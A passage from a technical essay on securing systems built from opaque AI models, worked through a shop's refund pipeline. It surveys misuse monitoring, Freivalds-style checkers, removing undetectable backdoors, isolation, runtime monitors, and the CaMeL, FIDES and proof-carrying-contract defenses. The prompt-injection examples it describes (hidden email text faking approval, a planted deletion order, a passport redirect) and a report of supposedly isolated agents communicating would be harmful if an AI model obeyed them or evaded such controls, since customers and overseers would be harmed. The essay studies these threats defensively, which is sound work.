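The refund system's providers are in the same position as the teller. If a reply contains a stranger's address, Writer's provider cannot know that the address does not belong to the customer who made the claim. Assessor's provider may know whose record it was but never sees the reply. Refusing every request that might contribute to harm would also turn away honest customers, who make the same requests.

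One remedy is to judge an account's requests together instead of one at a time. Brown and colleagues recommend that providers keep a history of each user's requests and block the user if the history contains enough evidence of misuse. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, records which components of known harmful projects a user has obtained, and flags the user once they have enough of the components of any one project. It never removes a component from the record, so an attacker cannot hide the important requests among thousands of harmless ones. But as with Spera's rules, experts have to list the components in advance. Isak and Dressman also assume that attackers do not spread their work over several accounts.

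The timing of a warning also matters, because a monitor that flagged every user at the first request would catch every attacker but be useless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore counts a warning as correct only if it comes within a window that ends when the harm is carried out, so a warning that comes too early earns no credit.

Account histories do not help when the steps go to different companies, unless those companies share what they know. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have voluntarily agreed to do so. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, testified in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta,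 Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged such information and plan to try sharing it with other AI companies. Muncaster's (2026) *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that a separate industry group has announced plans for a similar exchange.

This kind of sharing can warn a company about a known attacker or method. It works less well for requests that look ordinary to every company that receives them, because no company has a reason to report them. Pooling all requests would solve that problem but expose the private business of every honest user. Anybody can also download the weak models used in Jones and colleagues' text and code experiments and run them on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests.

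Jones and colleagues recommend testing each new model together with those already available, and repeating the tests as more appear, but a provider can never try every combination an attacker might choose. The shop's task is much easier because it knows which four models it uses and can see every call. It can look for pairs like r and m in its own design and limit which tools each component can use.

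### Fair components and an unfair system

R4 raises the same question about fairness: whether a system treats people fairly if each component does. Strict equality is out of reach for models that draw their tokens at random, but Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition that allows for randomness. Let D(u, v) be a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much two people differ in the respects that matter for a decision. A procedure that says yes to u with probability p_u and to v with probability p_v is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

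|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

For decisions with more than two outcomes, the left side becomes the largest difference in probability across all sets of outcomes. Choosing D is often the hardest part, and Dwork and Ilvento take D as given.

This definition is weaker than R4 in one respect, because equal claims (D = 0) need only have the same chance of a refund, so one customer may still get a refund when the other doesn't. It is stronger in another respect, because it also limits how differently the system may treat claims that are nearly equal.

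One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples is college admissions. Suppose two students' qualifications are 0.5 and 0.01, so D is 0.49, and two colleges each admit a student with a probability equal to the student's qualification. Each college is fair, since the gap between the students is exactly 0.49. But what matters to a student is getting into at least one college. If the colleges decide independently, the probabilities are

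1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75 and 1 − (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.02

The gap is now 0.73, well above the fairness limit of 0.49. Adding a second identical college multiplies the gap by 2 − p_u − p_v, so the gap widens whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1. With many colleges, it eventually shrinks because nearly everyone gets in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that adding a fair college to a fair system keeps the system fair if every student has at least a 50% chance of admission both under the existing system and at the new college.

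In the refund system, by contrast, Assessor and Reviewer must both agree. If each independently accepts a strong claim with probability 0.99 and a doubtful one with probability 0.5, both accept the strong claim with probability 0.98 and the doubtful one with probability 0.25. The gap between the two claims again grows from 0.49 to 0.73.

Components can also be fair by different standards. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten equally qualified students, of whom two can pay the fees and eight need help. The aid office offers every student a full grant with the same probability p. Both offices treat the ten alike, but the two who can pay will attend with or without a grant, while the other eight will attend only with probability p. The shop would have this problem if it added a fraud filter that treats customers alike when they have made the same number of earlier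 claims. The filter could be perfectly fair by that measure and still break R4, because the refund rules don't depend on earlier claims.

Fair components can also produce unfair results when they compete. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. An employer bids to reach each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids to reach the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and always outbids the employer. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, outside trivial cases, no rule for settling such conflicts guarantees fair results for every combination of fair advertisers.

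They also offer a remedy that works without looking inside the components. The website first picks an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then checks whether that advertiser wants the space. With even odds, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.4, but the space stays empty more often.

Unfair components can also form a fair system. Suppose one model proposes 10 euros too little whenever an email contains spelling mistakes, and another proposes 10 euros too much. If the shop pays the average of the two proposals, spelling does not affect the payment. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing individual components cannot safely establish whether a system is fair or unfair. The auditor therefore has to send pairs of equal claims through the whole refund system and compare the payments.

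Even that can miss unfairness caused by the order of the claims. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a company that interviews candidates one by one and stops when it has filled the job, which favors people who heard about the opening early from friends. If the shop stopped paying refunds once it had spent a monthly budget, a customer who claimed for a broken kettle on the 3rd would get 40 euros, while one with an equal claim on the 28th might get nothing. An auditor who resets the budget before every trial would not see this difference.

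## Checking answers instead of trusting the component

If a program can check every answer to a task, the auditor doesn't need to learn about the models themselves, such as how often they fail or whether they fail together. The shop can use the right answers and discard the wrong ones. This is the strongest case for the black-box principle, because the component can stay opaque, or even be dishonest, without weakening the safety claim. This approach requires a checker, a trusted procedure that decides whether an answer is correct without trusting its source.

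### Testing a matrix product

The classic example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose a service multiplies two matrices A and B, each a table of n rows and n columns, and returns C as their product. Repeating the calculation by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion if n is 1,000. Freivalds' test is much cheaper:

1. Toss a coin n times to choose a column r of zeros and ones.
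2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result, to get A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Once every coin toss except the one for rⱼ has been made, entry i of Dr is d × rⱼ plus a fixed number. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes that entry by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The test therefore misses a wrong C with probability at most ½.

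If each round uses fresh coin tosses, the probability that all 20 rounds miss a wrong C is at most (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed for the full calculation.

By the rule of three, the auditor needed about 3 million clean trials to support a failure rate of one in a million, and that rate applied only to claims like those in the trials. Freivalds' bound requires no trials and holds for every A, B and C. It depends only on coin tosses that the checker makes after C has arrived, so even a service with an undetectable backdoor can't improve its chances of getting a wrong C accepted.

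### Program checkers and self-correction

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in 1989. Their program checker for a function f takes a program P and an input x, and may also call P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability, however P behaves on other inputs.

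If P is correct on x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may return either verdict. The checker must also be simpler than any known program for f, so that it isn't just a second implementation with its own bugs.

A checker can even use P to test P. Suppose P decides whether two networks have the same shape, meaning that relabeling the points of one can produce the other, and it answers "different". The checker picks one of the networks by a coin toss, relabels its points at random, and uses P to compare the result with the first network. If the networks have different shapes, a correct P answers "same" exactly when the checker picked the first. If they have the same shape, the relabeled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so P's answer matches the toss only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of accepting a wrong "different" to less than one in a million.

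Self-correction, which Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced in 1990, goes further and replaces wrong answers with right ones. Suppose P should return the last three digits of 37x but is wrong for 15% of the numbers from 0 to 999. To find the answer for a particular x, the user picks a random r from the same range and calculates

P(x + r) − P(r)

keeping only the last three digits throughout. If both answers are right, the result is 37(x + r) − 37r = 37x. Taken separately, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so each has a 15% chance of hitting an error. The result is therefore right with probability at least 70%, even if somebody made P fail at exactly this x. If the user repeats this with fresh values of r and takes the majority answer, 173 rounds are enough to make the chance of error less than one in a million.

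The user must know that P is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how the three researchers paired each corrector with a tester that establishes this. In the example, the tester can check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) at random points. A program that calculates 38x would also pass this test, so the tester must also check that P(x + 1) = P(x) + 37.

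The method also assumes that P doesn't store earlier questions. Neither r nor x + r reveals x by itself, but together they do, just as the published key and total revealed the 40-euro refund. A dishonest service that stored its calls could work out x and use it to adjust its second answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians now use programs to check work by AI models. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step.

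On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for prime numbers. Alpöge made it with the company's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and has no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof on four grounds:

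- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Nobody had to trust Claude or understand the argument. Torres notes that the checks don't explain the proof, but a safety claim needs only the result.

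The checker also has to be trustworthy. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a week-old version of an independent checker accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

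Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker that has a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura lists what users still have to trust, including the consistency of set theory and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against compiler bugs, Lean also includes a version of con-leche in another language. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

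A valid proof can still prove the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, examines 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

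Buzzard also shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version that only says "natural numbers" is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version with a sound checker, so the mistake would be discovered. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the checker would accept its proof.

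### Models trained to prove their answers

Checkers can also be much simpler than Lean. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier, a short program that may ask it questions before accepting or rejecting. People write the verifier for one particular task and prove that it has two properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer.
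- **Soundness:** no prover can make it accept a wrong answer with probability above a small number s, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the model can prove this by supplying 4 and −5. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor must also divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 18, so there can't be a larger one. A wrong answer can't pass this check, so s is zero for this task.

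The researchers trained a small model in several ways, with these results:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the last row is wrong slightly more often than the one in the first, but its user is better protected. The verifier rejects all of its wrong answers, along with the roughly 2.6% of answers that are right but lack a valid proof. Soundness holds for every input, while the 96% is an average, so the model may be less useful on unusual inputs, but the verifier still won't accept a wrong answer.

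Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. They report that rewarding models when a verifier accepts has since become a widespread way to train large language models. This training may make a model more accurate, but the guarantee applies only if the user also runs the verifier on each answer.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Self-correction can defend against backdoors that no test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious tax returns. The vendor has built the model so that a tiny change in how a taxpayer writes their address gets a fraudulent return approved. Self-correction never relies on the model's answer to the suspicious input itself.

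Suppose a shop uses a model to estimate the resale value of returned coffee machines, and the true value starts at 100 euros and falls by 2 euros a month. A backdoor makes the model return 90 euros for machines that are exactly 40 months old. To value such a machine, the shop queries the model at two random ages instead, say 10 and 25 months. The model returns 80 and 50 euros, and extending the straight line through these points gives the correct value of 20 euros at 40 months. The shop repeats this with other random ages and takes the median of the results, so a few wrong estimates don't affect the result.

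For an input with n variables, the method picks two random points on a line through that input so that each point, taken separately, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible inputs. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of labeled examples at least proportional to n.

However, extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 10 variables, a tolerance of 10 euros requires a model accurate to 5 cents.

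*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyzed an earlier idea of adding random noise to the input to disrupt the trigger. That works only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger can make. An attacker could also corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near the chosen one. Querying the model at points from the whole input range avoids this problem.

The defense requires that the model be accurate on most inputs and that the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The buyer can measure the model's accuracy with random samples. The researchers have methods for answers close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The buyer often has to assume that the answers have such a structure, but this is an assumption about the world, which the vendor doesn't control.

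Nobody knows how to choose random refund claims whose correct verdicts would determine the correct verdict on a particular claim, such as one about a chipped spout. The shop therefore can't use this method to remove a backdoor from Reviewer.

### Why a second model is not a checker

Reviewer accepts or rejects Assessor's answers, but without the guarantee that Freivalds' test provides. Each round of that test has at least a one-half chance of catching any wrong product, while the 5% of planted errors that Reviewer missed is an average over one set of tests. Reviewer may also share Assessor's mistakes, and a sentence in the form can influence its verdict. Repeated calls to Reviewer don't help in the same way as more rounds of Freivalds' test, each of which is a new chance to catch any error, because the calls, like repeated votes, all start from the same form.

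*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. No language model meets that description. Cryptographic evidence about the model doesn't solve this problem. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a "proof of inference", which certifies that an output came from a given model on a given input. Reviewer's provider could supply a valid proof of inference even when the verdict is wrong.

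A judge can still find errors for a checker to confirm. If Reviewer objects that the customer has already received a refund for this kettle, ordinary code can look up the payment. The shop can act on a confirmed objection without trusting Reviewer, but it can't treat a lack of objections as evidence that the claim is sound.

### What the shop can check

Ordinary code already enforces the limits on the amount in Assessor's contract, and it can check arithmetic and dates in the same way. Suppose a customer bought a kettle on March 3 and reported it broken on March 20, and the rule allows refunds within 30 days. The code can count the 17 days, but it has to take the dates from the shop's own records. If it used the dates Reader copied, it would check Assessor's arithmetic but miss any mistake in the copying. If Assessor relies on a manager's approval, the code can look for that approval in the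 staff log, which the white text in an email can't change.

These checks can make R3 much easier to meet. Assessor gets 200 claims in 10,000 wrong. Suppose 150 of these are errors in arithmetic, dates or limits, and the other 50 depend on whether the customer's story is true or how serious the damage is. The code stops all 150. Reviewer could then miss up to 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, and the system would still meet R3. Without the checks, Reviewer could miss only 20 of the 200, or 10%. However, the remaining errors are probably the hardest for Reviewer to catch.

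No checker can tell from an email whether the kettle arrived broken, because an honest customer and a dishonest one can send the same words. The shop could ask for a photograph or have someone inspect the returned kettle, but then it has to trust the photograph or the inspector.

The shop can also specify a check incorrectly. A program can perfectly enforce the rule that a refund must not exceed the price paid. But if a customer claims twice for the same 40-euro kettle, each refund obeys the rule and the shop pays 80 euros. The rule should have limited the total refunded for the item.

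## Restricting what components can reach and do

Even when no program can tell whether an answer is right, the shop can limit what a wrong answer does. Reviewer may approve an absurd refund, but only the payment code, which the shop wrote, can transfer the money. The shop can isolate a component by limiting it to declared channels and resources. It can also use a monitor, which is trusted code outside the components that watches their actions and blocks forbidden ones. Both methods work with opaque models because neither requires knowing how the models produce their answers.

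### Isolation

Partitioning, the avionics form of isolation, protects functions that share hardware from each other's faults as if each had its own hardware. In Rushby's account, a faulty component on a shared network might transmit over the others or without pause, so engineers add components that control when each one may transmit. On a shared processor, a small operating layer called a separation kernel prevents a faulty program from overwriting another's memory or taking all the computing time. The configuration that lists the permitted interactions on a modern aircraft runs to many megabytes.

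All this work only rules out forbidden flows. Rushby's example is a system that may release secret documents only after a "sanitizer" has removed the sensitive parts. Partitioning ensures that no document bypasses the sanitizer, but it doesn't show whether the sanitizer removes the right parts. The same limit applies to Reader, because the white text about a manager's approval takes a permitted route.

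Isolating a model call means starting it afresh, sending only the declared inputs, and giving the model no tools. The shop controls only its own side and has to rely on the provider's assurance that nothing carries over between calls. Even deliberate attempts to isolate AI systems can fail. In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during a test.

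### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each action just before it happens, does not know what would come next, and can only stop the run. Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result as two conditions. The actions in a single run must be enough to show whether it complies, and a compliant run must comply at every point along the way. Together these conditions describe the safety properties that Alpern and Schneider defined.

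A run that breaks a safety property has a first step that nothing afterwards can repair, and the monitor stops the run before that step. If a rule is not a safety property, some run that it forbids has no such step. Every beginning of that run could still continue into a run that the rule allows, so the monitor can't stop it at any point without also stopping allowed runs.

R1 passes this test because the payment code can use the amount and the staff log to detect the bad step, which is a transfer of more than 500 euros without staff approval.

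R3 isn't a safety property, because a single wrong payment doesn't break it. Rewording it as a limit on each block of 10,000 claims makes it one, but a monitor still couldn't enforce it, because nothing in the run shows whether the kettle really arrived broken. A monitor that could recognize wrong payments as they happen would block them all, so it wouldn't need the limit.

R4 compares two claims, so no single claim can show a violation. A monitor with a memory could treat the shop's whole history as one run, but stopping that run would not fix a violation. Suppose the shop paid Anna 40 euros for a chipped spout and is about to pay Ben 20 euros for an identical one. If the monitor stops the payment, Ben gets nothing and the outcome is even less equal. The monitor would have to change the payment to 40 euros. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later research on monitors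 that can also insert or suppress actions, and on how this changes what they can enforce. Such a monitor would still have to recognize that the two claims are equal, which takes the kind of judgment the shop bought the models for.

There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. The same paper describes a refinement of Schneider's model that separates actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of time, so it can't enforce a 14-day deadline for replies by blocking actions.

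A monitor also has a drawback when it works. Rushby notes that monitors make failures milder rather than eliminating them, by turning a malfunction into a loss of function. That helps if something else takes over. When the payment code blocks an 800-euro refund, a member of staff has to pick up the claim, or an honest customer will never get the refund.

R2 is a hyperproperty, so a monitor can't enforce it directly either. But the shop can replace it with a stricter rule about single runs, for example that nothing derived from another customer's record may enter a reply. This rule also forbids some harmless replies. To enforce it, a monitor needs information about where every value came from.

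### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps that kind of record for AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before anyone has fetched any outside data.
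2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns only the requested value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records its sources and who may read it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the tag.
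5. Before each tool call, a policy written by a person examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address, and send the message. An attacker has posted "delete all files" in the channel, along with a false address for Bob. The deletion instruction fails because the plan contains no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. The false address does replace the real one, but its tag shows that it came from an untrusted source, and a policy can block messages to such addresses.

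*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. The protection comes entirely from the interpreter and the policies, so it should still hold if the model is replaced.

CaMeL needs its policies as well as a planner that never sees untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model, even though the planner never saw the planted text. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In two trials without policies, the attacker took over the plan itself. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file said.

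How much CaMeL reduces usefulness is disputed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. In an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

Part of the disagreement may come from the setup. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that reads a tool's result before seeing any result, so it needs to know the format in advance, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't give it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several communicating agents, reports that the original evaluation also had to add these formats, and describes this as a modest, one-time job. The trade-off between security and usefulness may not be permanent, because *The LLMbda Calculus* reports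 that a system called Randori achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

When a plan is complete before anything runs, a program can also examine every path through it, whereas Schneider's monitor is limited because it observes only the steps taken so far. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's plans into a finite set of states and use a model checker, which explores all of them, to test each plan against rules. These can include liveness properties, such as that the plan eventually closes every incident ticket it opens. If a plan fails, the checker returns the offending path and the planner tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe plans. It also checks only the plan, so a ticket can still stay open if an outside service never answers.

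### Labels that let the planner see more

CaMeL's planner can't easily handle a request such as "do today's tasks on my to-do list", because the right steps depend on data it hasn't seen. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that chooses its next step after each result and hides data only when necessary.

FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and with the set of people who may read it. A value derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with confidential sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. Any answer based on both emails has the readers

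{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than anything the planner has seen, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. If its next step depends on the contents, it can query a quarantined model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, so an attacker who controls the data can influence the planner by at most one bit.

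FIDES enforces two main rules before a tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues prove that such label tracking can guarantee explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public part. Because g is fixed, the definition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent chose. Suppose an agent sends one of two standard letters depending on another customer's record. Neither letter contains anything from the record, so explicit secrecy holds, but the choice of letter reveals the secret. Costa and colleagues consider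 noninterference too strict because it would essentially ban publicly visible actions after any use of secret data.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either agent, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without attacks. The averages are calculated from the preceding four columns.

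| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The policies alone provide the security in these tests. They also make the agent less useful, and FIDES restores some of that usefulness, but far from all of it. The losses are largest where the next step depends on untrusted data, as it does in about 43% of the banking and chat tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. Many of the failures are by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

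GPT-4o often mixed up variable names, so a better model helps. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are now old, and current ones probably fail fewer tasks because of such mix-ups, but no model can complete a task that the policy prohibits.

Letting the planner see more also uses more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times, while the FIDES version had an overhead of 29.6 times because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

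### Several controls in a row

Real systems usually have more than one control, and different teams may have built them. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, show how a chain of individually sound controls can fail. In their example, a policy check approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". The next component looks up the merchant's account number, but an attacker has tampered with this component, so it fills in the attacker's account instead and signs the result. The last component finds a valid signature and a permitted type of action, but the signature proves only who made the change, not that the change was right.

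Zheng and Yang call this security-context discontinuity. A fact needed to justify the final action has disappeared, lost strength, changed its meaning, changed without authorization or gone out of date on the way. They prove that seven conditions together prevent it:

1. The chain begins with an authenticated request and a separate, authenticated grant of authority.
2. Each component guarantees what the next one assumes.
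3. Every security-relevant field stays the same, unless independent evidence justifies the change.
4. No component adds authority or upgrades untrusted data without separate permission.
5. The final permit covers the exact action, including its recipient and amount.
6. Immediately before acting, the last component confirms that the permit is still valid and unused.
7. No other route leads to the same effect.

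The second condition is ordinary assume-guarantee reasoning. In the merchant example, only the third condition fails. Meeting it would require a trusted directory to sign a statement that merchant 9 has this account number, and the system to check that statement without relying on the component that looked up the number.

In tests with 2,560 generated attacks, the full system let through no harmful action. The best incomplete combination, a policy check followed by a permit for the exact final action, let through 65.6%, because nothing ensured that the permit covered the same action the policy check had approved. The researchers also switched off single checks to find which mattered most. Allowing a second route to the same effect made 24 of 128 combinations of fault and setting exploitable again.

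These figures show that the program works as designed. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, wrote both the faults and the defense, used no language model, and warn against reading the zero as a real-world attack rate. The comparison with incomplete combinations is more informative because it shows that two sensible controls can achieve little when nobody checks the step between them.

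### A proof for every action

All the designs so far need someone to write rules for which actions are allowed. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that it is often easier to say what must never happen. It is easy to state that a car must not crash, but hard to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash. In their system, the parties state the conditions that must always hold, and the agent has to prove that each action preserves them.

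Let C be the set of acceptable states and let D(s, s′) mean that an action starting in state s could pass through or end in state s′. The agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(s, s′) then s′ is in C

and it must prove this for every acceptable starting state s that fits what it can see. It also has to show that D covers the action at all, since otherwise the statement would be true for the empty reason that no s′ exists. A program called the Airlock formulates the statement, checks the proof and only then performs the action. The agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.

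In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and no proof exists. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and its request to do so fails in the same way. The Airlock blocks both actions without needing to detect the bias toward commission or the prompt injection.

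Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the Airlock's software works correctly, that the proof checker is sound, and that the descriptions of what each tool can do are accurate. If the payment service charges a fee that its description omits, the agent can prove that it stays within the budget and still exceed it.

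The shop could use such a contract to require that the total refunded for an item never exceeds its price. This would catch double claims. If an item cost less than 800 euros, it would also stop a model from refunding 800 euros in two payments of 400, which R1 as worded allows. But ordinary code can add up past refunds without any proof. The method becomes worthwhile when a rule depends on everything an action might lead to, because a simple check at the time of the action can't decide whether such a rule is met.

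Some conditions still need judgment, and for these the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. In the travel example, the expert rates the hotels. If the shop appointed Reviewer as its expert on refunds, every payment Reviewer approved would count as justified, and the contract would hold even while the shop lost money on wrong payments.

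### Labels in the refund system

Of these designs, source and reader labels suit R1 and R2 best. Every claim goes through the same steps, so the shop doesn't need a planning model. Its own program can call the four models in a fixed order, give them no tools, and record where each value came from and who may read it.

For R1, the payment code accepts an approval only if its recorded source is the staff log, which no model can write to. If Anna's email contains the white text, the recorded source of the manager's supposed approval is still Anna's email, however many models have passed it on. A payment of 800 euros therefore waits for staff approval.

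For R2, Anna and the staff may read everything in her email and her record. If Assessor also receives Ben's record, its output has the readers

{Anna, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

and so does any reply that Writer bases on it. The program then doesn't send the reply to Anna. Since the order of the calls never changes, it can't reveal anything about Ben either.

However, Anna can see when a reply is blocked. If the program gave Assessor Ben's record only when Ben had recently complained, she could learn something about Ben from the missing reply. It is safer never to give Assessor the record and to keep the label check as a precaution against programming mistakes. The labels also cover only data that passes through the shop's program, so they would be wrong if Writer's provider reused text from Ben's claim in a reply.

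The labels help much less with R3. An example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. The shop can keep untrusted data from influencing the recipient by always refunding the card that paid for the order, but it can't do the same for the amount, because every refund depends on what the customer says.

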